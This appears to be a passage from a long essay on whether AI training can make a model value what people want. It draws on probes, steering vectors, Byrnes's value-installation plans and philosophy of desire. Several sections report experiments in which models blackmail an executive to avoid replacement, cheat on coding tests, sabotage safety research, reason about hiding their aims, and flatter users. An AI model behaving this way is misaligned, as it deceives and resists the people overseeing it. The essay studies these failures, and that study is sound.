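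These wants were also easy to find, since there were only two and the messages gave enough clues for any attentive reader. The messages were invented, and nobody had really built a birdhouse, so each label was what a sensible reader would infer from the message. The probe therefore can't distinguish a feature for what the sender wants from a feature for what a reader would believe the sender wants. Nobody could rule out the same alternative explanation for Ruth's contrast set.

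**Welfare.** In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a case in which a user sounds happy but is in danger. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged the model's activity on each emotion's stories to get a vector for that emotion. They then gave the model a message from a user who has taken some Tylenol, feels great and would like help getting more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers. The user was just as cheerful in both versions, so the model must have been responding to the danger.

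The same study shows that high accuracy can be misleading. The researchers trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character was feeling, and it was right 76% of the time even when the character was hiding the emotion, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion in them. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the stories they trained it on. Most of the other probes described here have not been tested as broadly.

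### Having a concept without acting on it

All six of Kwon's models represented what the sender wanted, but three of them often did not act on it. When senders wanted recognition, these three gave it only 57–65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three gave recognition 82–93% of the time.

Kwon could close most of this gap by steering. In the smallest Qwen model, steering raised how often people got the recognition they wanted from 65% to 98%. Three people who compared replies without knowing which were steered agreed that steering improved them a lot. But the obvious vector, the average difference between the two kinds of message, tended to make things worse, so Kwon had to search for another vector and the right layer to add it to. At full strength, this vector could also make the model give recognition to people who had explicitly asked for criticism. Adding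 it seems to have been more like telling the model that the sender wanted praise than making it care what the sender wanted.

Other attempts to intervene have had mixed results:

- Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered a small Gemma model and raised its accuracy at working out characters' beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. The steering also increased activity to do with perceiving emotion and reduced activity to do with questioning, so it did more than sharpen a concept of belief.
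- *BACH-V* (2026) reports probes that distinguish between different human values, both in abstract discussion and in concrete decisions. Steering changed the model's judgements of particular events and its decisions, but not its account of what a value means.
- In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's internal state was good at predicting how firmly it had settled on its next action. Steering that state produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as steering in a random direction. The paper points out that a different layer or direction might have worked.
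- *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a vector that made a model treat statements as factual at the start of a conversation. After a long conversation about chakras, the same vector had the opposite effect.

The last result complicates the simple picture of reinforcement, in which the update rule treats a feature as the same thing each time it appears. If the role of a direction inside the network can reverse during a conversation, a reward given early on might strengthen something that works differently later.

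Some human concepts strongly affect what a model does. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude, working as a company's email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, they asked it for a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive in the first test and cheated in the second when they added or subtracted a small amount of an emotion vector.

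| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

(The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the finished one recognised the test too often.)

The model learned these concepts by predicting human writing, and here they affect the assistant's choices. But the desperation belongs to the character the model is playing and doesn't represent what anyone else needs. The "loving" vector looks more promising, because it becomes more active as the model prepares to answer almost any user, including one who has just complained. When the researchers increased it, though, the model became more sycophantic. It normally gave a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters polite reasons for doubt. With "loving" increased, it told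 them they had a profound gift. Rewarding this kind of warmth would produce an AI that makes people feel cared for, which is one of the signs Ruth's trainers were trying to rule out.

### What training changes

Probes show which concepts a model has, but shard theory also predicts that training will attach value to them. *The Value Axis* (2026) tests this on a very small scale. The researchers had found a direction in a model's activity that tracks whether its work on a task is going well. They then trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word over three or four random alternatives. Before training, that word activated the direction more strongly than the alternatives did in 21% of trials, close to chance. After training, it did so in 36.2%.

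Training a preference can raise an internal signal of value, even though nothing in the training mentions that signal. The effect appeared when the model produced the word, but not when the word appeared in the user's message, and increasing the signal on one of the user's options didn't make the model choose that option. The signal may therefore reflect confidence in a choice already made, which would be weaker evidence of valuing than a signal that guided choices.

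Training on bad behaviour produces more dramatic changes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training on insecure code had made models broadly hostile, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One explanation is that pretraining has taught the network what kinds of people there are. According to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, the range of possible characters is limited, so training that makes a character worse in one respect tends to make it worse in others. In a more harmless example from the essay, models trained on archaic bird names began to answer other questions in Victorian prose.

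In 2025, researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing the network's internal features before and after this kind of training. A feature for a "toxic persona" influenced the misbehaviour more than any other. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples undid the damage. This is reassuring for anyone repairing a model, but it suggests that a good character might be just as easy to undo.

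An experiment Anthropic published in November 2025 comes closer to the kind of training shard theory describes, because it used reinforcement on realistic tasks. The researchers gave a pretrained model some information about how to cheat on programming tests, for instance by ending the program early so that the tests appear to pass, and then trained it on real coding tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims half the time.

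The most informative comparison was with a model whose instructions said that cheating was acceptable. It cheated just as much and earned the same kind of rewards, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. Shard theory has a natural explanation. When a model cheats against instructions, a feature like "I am doing something wrong" is probably active, and the reward strengthens it along with the cheating. If cheating is allowed, that feature is inactive, so the reward doesn't strengthen it. The researchers didn't measure such a feature, so this is only an interpretation, but the result is hard to explain if training responds only to actions and rewards.

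### Training a model to be good for humanity

If a model's idea of a bad character can affect so much of its behaviour, perhaps its idea of a good one can too. Anthropic tested this in 2023, with models much weaker than today's. It used constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against written principles and its judgements become the training reward. The researchers replaced the usual list of principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it surprisingly well, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no particular interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. Longer lists still gave better control over specific kinds of harm.

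Anthropic has since moved towards much longer documents that explain their reasons. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to use its judgement in most matters and sets a few absolute limits. Claude is meant to attend to what a person is requesting, the goal behind the request, the standards they haven't mentioned, their right to make their own decisions and their long-term wellbeing. These are some of the neighbouring concepts that made Ruth's errands difficult. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh them against each other, rather than relying on reward alone to pick out the right one. The constitution describes what its designers intend, but a model could learn to write and act in accordance with it for several different reasons.

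One of those reasons is a correlate missing from Ruth's table. On every errand, what Ruth wants is also what a helpful assistant would bring. A network that has learned to play a helpful assistant will have a feature for what that character would do, and the feature will be active whenever the network is rewarded. Redwood Research expects goals that apply everywhere to have an advantage, and doing what a helpful assistant would do is such a goal. Such a network would still use its concept of Ruth's wants, but only because it needs to know them to play the part. All the results on emergent misalignment and constitutions fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the explanation that the network values Ruth getting what she wants.

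The difference might not matter much in practice. If the character cares about Ruth and the network plays it faithfully, she gets her bus tickets. But the difference could matter when playing the character becomes difficult or disadvantageous.

### How far can a character stretch?

*how persona training could fail* compares the network to an actor. Suppose your parent is dying, and a producer pays an actor to follow you and copy everything you do. For a week, nobody watching can tell which of you is grieving. Then a doctor offers to sell each of you a cure for $100,000. You pay at once, but the actor refuses because he took the job for the money.

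The actor had a motive of his own before he took the part. Anthropic's persona selection model also compares the network to an actor or an author, but that doesn't mean the network has such a motive. The risk is greater if long reinforcement gives it one, such as a strong pull towards whatever passes the tests. Anthropic's cheating model gives some reason for concern. After researchers trained it further with ordinary conversations and human feedback, it took on the good character only in situations like those in that training. It behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

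*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes a different objection that would apply even to a sincere character. It accepts that the persona model works for current AI. Claude's character affects both which plans the model considers, as in Pope's example of the burning building, and which it selects.

But long reinforcement on maths and programming rewards whatever improves those two steps, whether or not it preserves the character. It will also give the model concepts that no human author had. The essay uses nonsense words to stand for such concepts, asking what a virtuous Claude from 2026 would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge". Its pretraining doesn't contain the answer, so the model will have to extend the character somehow. People who became much wiser would also have to extend their values, but they would do it by living and reflecting. The essay argues that there is no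 reason to expect a model that has been solving programming problems for rewards to extend them in the same direction. It also argues that a natural concept of goodness probably wouldn't guide the model back, because the simple versions people have proposed all leave out much of what the author cares about.

One commenter replied that humans have no examples of kind, superintelligent people to follow either. The commenter thought it unfair to compare a specific way of training AI with an unspecified, ideal way for humans to grow up, since some real ways of making people smarter might go wrong for the same reason. Another commenter expected values to carry over as a model becomes more capable, because nothing in training makes it consider what a superintelligence would do. This commenter worried more about characters that were never good. Pretraining data includes many stories about rebellious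 machines and slaves who turn on their masters, and a resentful character might behave well until it became powerful enough to stop pretending.

There is little evidence yet about which is right. In both models where Kwon made the comparison, the representation of what a sender wants was equally easy to find before and after instruction tuning, but that training was short and mostly aimed at making the models helpful. In Xu's experiments, robot training made most properties of objects harder to read. To find out what happens to representations of wants, researchers would need to repeat the birdhouse test throughout a long run of reinforcement learning on tasks where nobody's feelings matter, and check at each stage whether the model still acts on what it represents.

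Carlsmith thinks we may not need a model whose values survive unlimited growth. If a model follows instructions and refuses to seize power, its motives can be somewhat strange, just as an image classifier can be useful despite making mistakes no human would. He would rather use such models to help with the harder problem than let one pursue its own idea of human flourishing without correction. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI smarter than we are.

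## Can designers attach value to a chosen concept directly?

Ruth's trainers can only choose errands that strengthen "want" more than its rivals, because they can't tell the AI which concept a reward is for. But if researchers can find a concept by reading a network's internal activity, they might be able to attach value to it directly. Steven Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) proposes this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Byrnes didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, but he had no better one, and he thought it would occur to anyone building an AI of this kind.

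### Loving the moon

The plan applies to an AI that learns the way Byrnes thinks brains do. Its world model produces thoughts, including possible plans. A separate value function scores each thought, and the AI carries out the plans that score well. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only the world model, while trying a new hobby and enjoying it also changes the value function.

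Byrnes asks us to imagine that the person we admire most announces that the moon is the best thing there is. An impressionable listener might come to love the moon. She would gaze at it, collect moon-themed cards, volunteer for a mission there and try to stop a villain from blowing it up. Nobody would have to reward her for each of these actions, because making the concept of the moon more valuable to her would also make plans that involve it more valuable.

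In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

**value of a thought = sum of (weight of each part × value of that part)**

Suppose that, in a person's mind, a moon poster is half "the moon" and half "a poster on the wall". If the value of "the moon" rises from 0 to 10 and the value of "a poster on the wall" stays at 0, the value of the thought of owning a moon poster rises from 0 to 5. The thought of blowing up the moon also includes the moon, but Byrnes expects it to score badly because the moon is there at first and then disappears.

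To do the same with an AI, designers would let it learn until it knew what people mean by "human flourishing". They would then find the internal activity that represents this concept, assign it a very high value, and perhaps set all other values to zero. The AI would then judge plans by how strongly they activated the concept. The designers would have to make this change after the AI understood flourishing but before it was able and willing to hide its thoughts or copy itself elsewhere.

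An AI that valued only flourishing might neglect to charge its batteries. A perfect planner would foresee that charging them helps people flourish, but a real one probably needs habits. Byrnes would therefore let useful steps pick up some value from the goals they serve. Since nothing in the AI's code separates means from ends, it might later decide it cares about charged batteries for their own sake. Byrnes accepts this risk and hopes the AI will keep valuing flourishing more, because a step gains less value than the goal it serves.

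Byrnes chose flourishing for practical reasons. He also considered coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. But he has no idea what this would look like in practice, so he doubts that an AI could recognise it, and he thinks the method needs a concept that the AI treats as a single unit. Another candidate, "I am being helpful", is hard to locate in the AI. To find the activity that corresponds to it, researchers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere.

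The concept "Ruth gets what she wants" avoids this last problem, because an AI can watch other people get what they want. But the concept combines a person, her view of the world and an outcome, so it may not be a single unit. Designers could try a more general one, such as "someone gets their wish", but an AI that valued this might look for whoever had the easiest wishes to grant.

### Searching with labelled videos

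In the simplest version, the AI watches a lot of videos, and researchers note what is active inside it when somebody says "human flourishing". Byrnes has also suggested that people label the videos second by second, marking both scenes where someone is flourishing and moments when someone says the words.

Byrnes concedes that researchers might instead find the activity for a person saying "human flourishing" in a video, and create an AI that wants to hear the phrase. He would have them study when the activity occurs and what it connects to before assigning it any value. They could show the AI a happy family picnic at which nobody mentions flourishing, and a lecturer using the phrase in an empty hall. These examples form another contrast set, which people still have to label correctly. But the AI isn't yet rewarded for what the labellers believe, so their mistakes don't train it to deceive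 them. The AI also has to understand that videos aren't real, which might require some training in a robot body.

The labels might also identify a mixture of flourishing and something close to it, such as cheerfulness. Suppose a plan scores 8 for each unit of flourishing and 2 for each unit of cheerfulness. The two go together in most videos, so the mixture looks right. But a plan that adds five units of cheerfulness and no flourishing scores 10, which beats the 8 for a plan that adds one unit of flourishing. A small error in the search could therefore determine what the AI does once it finds an easy way to cheer people up.

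Byrnes's announcement *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) warns against relying on this kind of search. Some of what an AI learns may be very hard to describe, like a charming salesperson's instincts. Even if researchers could understand any one item in its world model, there would be millions, and the AI would keep changing them as it learned. A company that kept pausing its AI to check might also lose to a less careful competitor.

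### The paper moon

Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to fool itself into believing that people are flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't make herself believe that it was a paper circle taped to her ceiling, because she would judge that plan by her present values, and the real moon would still be in danger.

A critic in the comments replied that people make this kind of mistake all the time. If all you can perceive of the moon is a white circle, the critic argued, you will protect a white circle, even one made of paper. People who say they value peace and harmony often just avoid arguments, which makes conflicts harder to resolve. They may also resist correction. Someone who accepts that the moon is a huge, distant rock has to protect something far harder to protect than paper. Since the paper already counts as the moon by her current standards, she has little reason to accept the better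 concept.

Byrnes answered that he can care about creatures too far away for anyone ever to observe. He also distinguished three kinds of failure that he thought the critic had conflated. Designers might attach value to the wrong concept, the AI might act on short-term desires that conflict with its long-term ones, or it might have the right desires but make a factual mistake.

The critic agreed that people can care about things they can't see, but argued that they need some way to represent those things. Someone who can't tell a happy smile from a pained one can try to care about happiness, but in practice will care about the shape of people's mouths.

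Byrnes is right that an agent can care about things it can't see, as Wentworth's latent variables also show. But Byrnes's reply doesn't remove the critic's worry. If the AI's concept of flourishing doesn't distinguish contentment from resignation, assigning that concept a higher value won't add the distinction. The AI will use the same faulty concept to judge plans that make people resigned, and will rate those plans highly. Diamonds are easier because designers can use a jeweller's test to teach the AI how they differ from glass.

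The critic was more hopeful about what would happen later, expecting a powerful AI's desires to become more coherent with experience, much as a child who makes herself sick on sweets loses the taste for them. Byrnes thinks the child loses the taste because her brain sends a negative reward, and his AI would have no comparable process after the initial change. He also worries that an AI might regret wiping out humanity only after it had done so.

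### When the concept has no clear answer

By 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic. His essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a concept like flourishing as a bundle of associations that usually go together. A new plan may fit some of them and not others. For example, a helpful AI might have to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would keep thinking about it and see how each possibility felt. Byrnes doesn't know what the AI would do. It might choose more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace "flourishing" with new concepts that have no value attached, and become indifferent to people.

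He thinks we underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good". When we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we consult our own moral feelings, so the concept seems to cover every case. An AI without such feelings has only its learned associations.

One commenter doubted that the AI would be so helpless, because models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions they picked up from human writing and later training. The commenter also argued that people learn much of their morality from culture, and that for most of history their instincts did not lead them to object to slavery. Byrnes had anticipated the point about language models. He thinks they do well on strange scenarios because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, and that a truly new situation would be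 more like showing today's world to an ancient Egyptian. The commenter's examples show that an AI can learn a lot of moral judgment from text, but Byrnes's plan attaches value to only one concept, so the AI would have to apply that judgment whenever it decided what counts as flourishing.

Turner's robot could avoid doubtful cases by making typical diamonds. An AI that did the same with human flourishing might produce lives that closely matched today's idea of a good life. Byrnes thinks such an AI might stop people from using technology to alter themselves, because their descendants would no longer fit "human flourishing" very well.

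### Later rewards

If the AI went on learning from rewards, they could undo the designers' work. A simple rule for updating the value function is:

**change in value = learning rate × (reward − current value)**

Suppose designers set the value of flourishing to 10, but the AI receives an average reward of 1 when it thinks about flourishing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls to 9.1 after one update, about 4.1 after ten and about 1.4 after thirty. Byrnes would either switch off these updates or change the code so that the value couldn't fade and no other value could rival it, but freezing a value has its own dangers.

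### From cheese to character

Experiments have come closer to finding and changing concepts than to attaching value to them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues, is an early example with a physical target. They studied a simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

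The researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. By raising the activity at a different position, they could often send the mouse there instead. They also subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, and the mouse then largely ignored the cheese. They had only partial control, because the mouse was still drawn towards the corner.

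This is good evidence that researchers can find a physical concept and use it to redirect an agent. But changing where the mouse's network represents the cheese is more like changing what the mouse believes than what it likes. Byrnes's plan would leave the represented position alone and change how much the mouse favoured reaching the cheese.

Work on human-directed concepts has the same limitation. Kwon's vector and the "loving" vector changed how models replied, but neither gave a model a lasting concern for what someone wanted.

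Two studies from 2025 used vectors during training, which can have lasting effects. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions for evil, sycophancy and making things up in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The further additional training moved a model along one of these directions, the more of that trait it showed, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Subtracting the vector while the model answered questions reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better, leaving the model with less of the bad trait and little loss of general ability.

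Adding an "evil" vector during training can make a model less evil afterwards. The factor (*a* − *p*) in the policy-gradient rule suggests why, since training on example answers works in a similar way. If the added vector already makes the model likely to give the answer in the training data, the weights barely change. So when the researchers remove the vector, the model hasn't learned to produce the trait on its own. By the same reasoning, adding a vector for kindness while training a model on kind answers could teach it less kindness.

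Helena Casademunt and colleagues, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removed unwanted concepts from a model's internal activity during training. When they trained a model on the insecure code that had made Betley's models hostile, this method reduced misaligned answers tenfold without making the model worse at the training task.

| Target | Change | Effect | Side effect or limit |
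|---|---|---|---|
| Position of cheese | Raise activity at another position | Mouse often goes there | Still drawn to the corner |
| Bad character traits | Add their vectors during training | Model learns less of the trait | Little loss of general ability |
| Concepts behind misalignment | Remove them during training | Ten times fewer misaligned answers | No loss on the training task |

The last row suggests another way to help Ruth's trainers. If they could blank out "she smiles" and "the grader believes she wants it" whenever they gave a reward, neither feature could gain weight, and they wouldn't need to stage cases where the grader was wrong. But they would have to find every copy of those features, and the mouse's network used eleven channels to represent one piece of cheese. A network might also learn a new way to compute the grader's belief.

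### Rewarding the thought

Trainers could also use a probe to set the reward, giving the AI more when its internal activity matches "she has what she wants". Yudkowsky has warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches a network to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes a related fear that the technique would align AI poorly but still spoil the tools researchers need for checking it. The essay defends the research partly by arguing that leading companies would find the technique very inconvenient to adopt. *Intentional design*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, argues for steering models during training. It says developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again.

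Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that doing this in a straightforward way with language models is almost certainly a very bad idea. But he thinks brains do something similar. A person can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to what she believes as well as to what she sees. In his account, that reward changes her desires but doesn't directly change the beliefs it depends on, so she isn't under direct pressure to distort her beliefs about her friend.

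A language model has no such clear division. One commenter suggested applying these updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist. A week after publishing the essay, Byrnes added a note about a loophole that remains even with the division. If an AI happens to try a form of deception that the probe misses, the reward will make it more likely to try that deception again. People also find ways around their own compassion, for example by not thinking about someone's suffering.

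### Which targets Byrnes thinks he can install

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers how designers could install a goal in an AI that pursues it ruthlessly. He has ideas for installing goals that are single concepts, are concrete, can be quickly checked against the facts, or relate to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a goal like "what an idealized version of us would want".

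Diamonds meet these standards well. They are concrete, the AI probably has a single concept for them, and a jeweller can check a stone on the spot. "Ruth feels pleased" also qualifies because it is about a feeling. "What Ruth wants" fits much less well because no immediate test reveals it and her feelings can conflict with it, as when she wants a blood test but is miserable throughout.

A target that designers can install may still be unsafe. Byrnes thinks an AI that ruthlessly pursued people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. If its goal were for people to be immediately pleased with its answers, it would try to convince them whether or not it was right. If the goal were for them to be pleased eventually, it might take over the world and brainwash them. He therefore wants to combine concern for people's feelings with motives such as honesty and pride in being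 helpful.

Designers would still have to find the AI's concepts of human feelings before attaching value to them. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch many hours of video and then searching its world model for those concepts, a search much like the one in his 2023 plan. Feelings may be easier to find than flourishing, but this search can go wrong too. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe for hidden emotions, and it was unreliable.

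## Does the concept of wanting survive a better psychology?

Suppose designers attach value to an AI's concept of what people want while the AI still knows little about how minds work. As it learns more, it may arrive at a better account of human behaviour that has no place for wants as we ordinarily think of them. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that a capable AI will outgrow a family of concepts that designers hope to use, including agency, helpfulness and manipulation. An ontology here is the set of basic kinds of thing in a world model.

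### An everyday theory of free will

Byrnes starts from our habit of treating our own reactions as properties of the things we react to. For example, we call a dirty nappy disgusting because it disgusts us. Similarly, people and animals, unlike stones, keep surprising us however closely we watch them, so we come to think of them as unpredictable by nature.

We say that a thing wants something when we can't predict its movements but can predict where they will lead. If we watch someone drinking coffee, we can't foresee exactly how her hand will move to the mug, but we expect the coffee to reach her mouth. Byrnes thinks we picture her desire for the coffee as having no cause. We picture our own desires in the same way, and this gives us the intuition of free will. It also explains why learning the causes of our behaviour can feel like a threat. Someone who hears that an empty stomach releases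 the hormone ghrelin may feel that the hormone, rather than she, chose her lunch.

Concepts such as manipulation and empowerment build on this one. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back through Ahmed to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. We think of a person as empowered when she gets what she wants and that want comes from her own free will.

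But human choices do have causes, so nothing in the world matches the intuition, which works only while those causes are hidden from us. A better model of a person predicts more of her choices from her biology and circumstances, making it harder to say which of them began with her. Someone stacking rocks never wonders whether she is letting them fulfil themselves, and Byrnes expects a capable AI to see people in much the same way. Its desires will depend on its concepts, which will tend to match the world, so he doesn't expect a desire not to manipulate people to restrain it for long.

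He has a practical reason to worry. He wants an AI to respect people's preferences and norms so that it won't drug them to give them pleasure. But the AI might gradually shift those norms until people approved of the drugs, while respecting the current ones at every step. To prevent this, he would like a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on the faulty intuition.

The argument is weaker for wanting than for manipulation. One commenter pointed out that engineers already have a good concept of a system that controls for something, meaning that it acts to bring things closer to some target. A thermostat does this, and its behaviour clearly has causes. Byrnes agreed that definitions like this capture much of what we mean by wanting, and thought it pointless to argue about whether to call the more precise concept "wanting". But a thermostat set to 20 degrees controls for 20 degrees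 no matter who turned the dial. An AI could use the engineers' concept to identify what a person is aiming at, but not to judge whether anyone had the right to change her aim.

Another commenter defined deception without mentioning free will: one agent says false or misleading things, and the other then acts on them in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. This definition covers Bob and the button, but not an AI that tells a person only the truth and chooses and orders what it tells her so that she ends up wanting something else.

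### Could wants go the way of alchemy?

Philosophers have denied free will for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* mentions Holbach, who argued in 1770 that nothing in human psychology corresponds to our ordinary notion of freedom. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that beliefs and desires might not exist either.

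Churchland treats our everyday talk about minds as a theory, which he calls folk psychology. It has laws, though we rarely state them. For example, if a person wants to stay dry, believes an umbrella will keep her dry and is able to take one, she will take it unless she has a conflicting desire or a better plan. Like any theory, folk psychology could be false, and Churchland thinks its record is poor. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how we catch a ball, and we are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was. People also use it to explain less than they once did, since they no longer attribute the behavior of the wind and the sea to moods, and it doesn't connect with neuroscience.

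Churchland compares folk psychology to alchemy. Alchemists said that metals shine and melt because they contain a spirit called mercury. Chemists later developed a better theory and stopped talking about spirits, rather than discovering what this spirit was made of.

One defence of the concept is that a want is defined by what it does, so it doesn't matter whether neuroscientists find anything in the brain that looks like one. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have protected a bad theory from refutation in the same way, by defining "having the spirit of mercury" as a tendency to shine, melt and mix with other metals. He claims only that we should take seriously the possibility that desires don't exist.

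Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered him with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, except for nine strays, we can instead send a short rule for drawing the bars and a list of the strays. Identifying a dot takes 10 bits, so the list needs only 90. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found it. Wants and beliefs describe a pattern in what people do. The description has exceptions, but it lets us predict a great deal of behavior from little information.

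Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, a page of teaching material, gives an example from Dennett that shows how much calculation the concept of wanting saves. A woman answers the telephone, and we hear her say that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. We predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. Dennett borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick the idea of Martians who predict human behaviour by calculating the path of every particle. They could make the same prediction, but only after working out, among much else, how the driver would brake to avoid a collision five miles away. If they had no concept of wanting, our success would look like magic to them.

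The Martians would also miss something true. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But they wouldn't understand what had happened unless they saw that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

Dennett agrees that neuroscience could predict some of what folk psychology gets wrong, but each gain in accuracy makes the predictions harder to compute. To replace the concept of wanting, scientists would need to find a pattern that is more accurate and nearly as compact. Churchland expects that they will find one. Dennett calls this a hunch and offers to bet against it.

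If Churchland is right, a capable AI will understand people through concepts that don't correspond to wants, and "what she wants" will remain in its world model mainly as something people say. If Dennett is right, people do have wants, and the AI can find them. An AI with enormous resources has less need to save computation, but Dennett's point about the stockbroker still applies. If an AI knows Ruth wants to be at a concert by eight, it knows she would take any train that gets her there in time, and it doesn't have to simulate her reaction to each one. Language models also need the concept of wanting to predict what people write.

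Dennett's defence may not settle what a person wants, though. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both descriptions predict her behaviour well over the years, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. Whoever is wrong can treat the error as an exception, as the other did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which description captured her real beliefs. An AI could therefore be right that Ruth has wants and still have two equally good accounts of what they are.

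### Refined, split or abandoned

As scientists learn more, they may refine a concept, split it, or abandon it. Chemists refined the concept of carbon when they defined it by its six protons, and nearly everything that people had called carbon still counted. People once thought of weight as belonging to an object itself, but physicists split that concept into the object's mass, which is the same on the Moon, and the pull of gravity on it, which is weaker there. Scientists abandoned the alchemists' spirits and phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released.

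Byrnes and Churchland both warn of abandonment. What psychologists have actually done to wanting over the past forty years looks more like a split.

### Wanting without liking

We usually enjoy getting what we want, and for a long time neuroscientists thought that one brain chemical, dopamine, explained both the wanting and the enjoyment. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains, and the rats never ate or drank voluntarily again. But when the researchers put a sweet liquid in their mouths, the rats licked their lips just as healthy rats do, and they could still learn to find the taste disgusting. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more pleasure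 in eating it.

The same division appears in people. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they like them. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have little motivation to seek them out.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the pull that dopamine produces, to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which involves a goal and a plan. Pleasure is a third process, and people normally experience all three together.

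| Process | What it is | A case where it parts from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based wanting | Aiming at something because of what one remembers and expects | An addict sincerely wants to quit but still feels a strong urge to take the drug |
| "Wanting" | A pull towards a reward, often set off by a sight or sound | Cocaine users work for a dose they can't feel |
| "Liking" | The pleasure of getting it | A rat without dopamine enjoys sugar but won't fetch it |

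In the cocaine study, users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or change their heart rate. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

An animal can also "want" something it has only bad memories of. In an experiment that Berridge describes, rats learned that whenever a certain lever appeared, they would get a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. Researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, though they hadn't yet tasted salt in their new condition.

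Rolls (2025) does not accept such a sharp division. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that a single specification of a goal accounts for both the effort to reach it and the feeling on getting it, since it would be inefficient for evolution to specify them separately. That may be why the two normally go together, but the rats without dopamine still show that an animal can lose one without losing the other.

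An AI that knew all this would have three concepts in place of one. Suppose Ruth is trying to give up smoking and reaches for a packet at a party. Her goal is not to smoke, but she feels a strong pull towards the cigarette, and she may get little pleasure from it. Before asking whether she wants the cigarette, the AI would have to decide whether "wants" refers to her goal, the pull or the pleasure.

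### Preferences made on the spot

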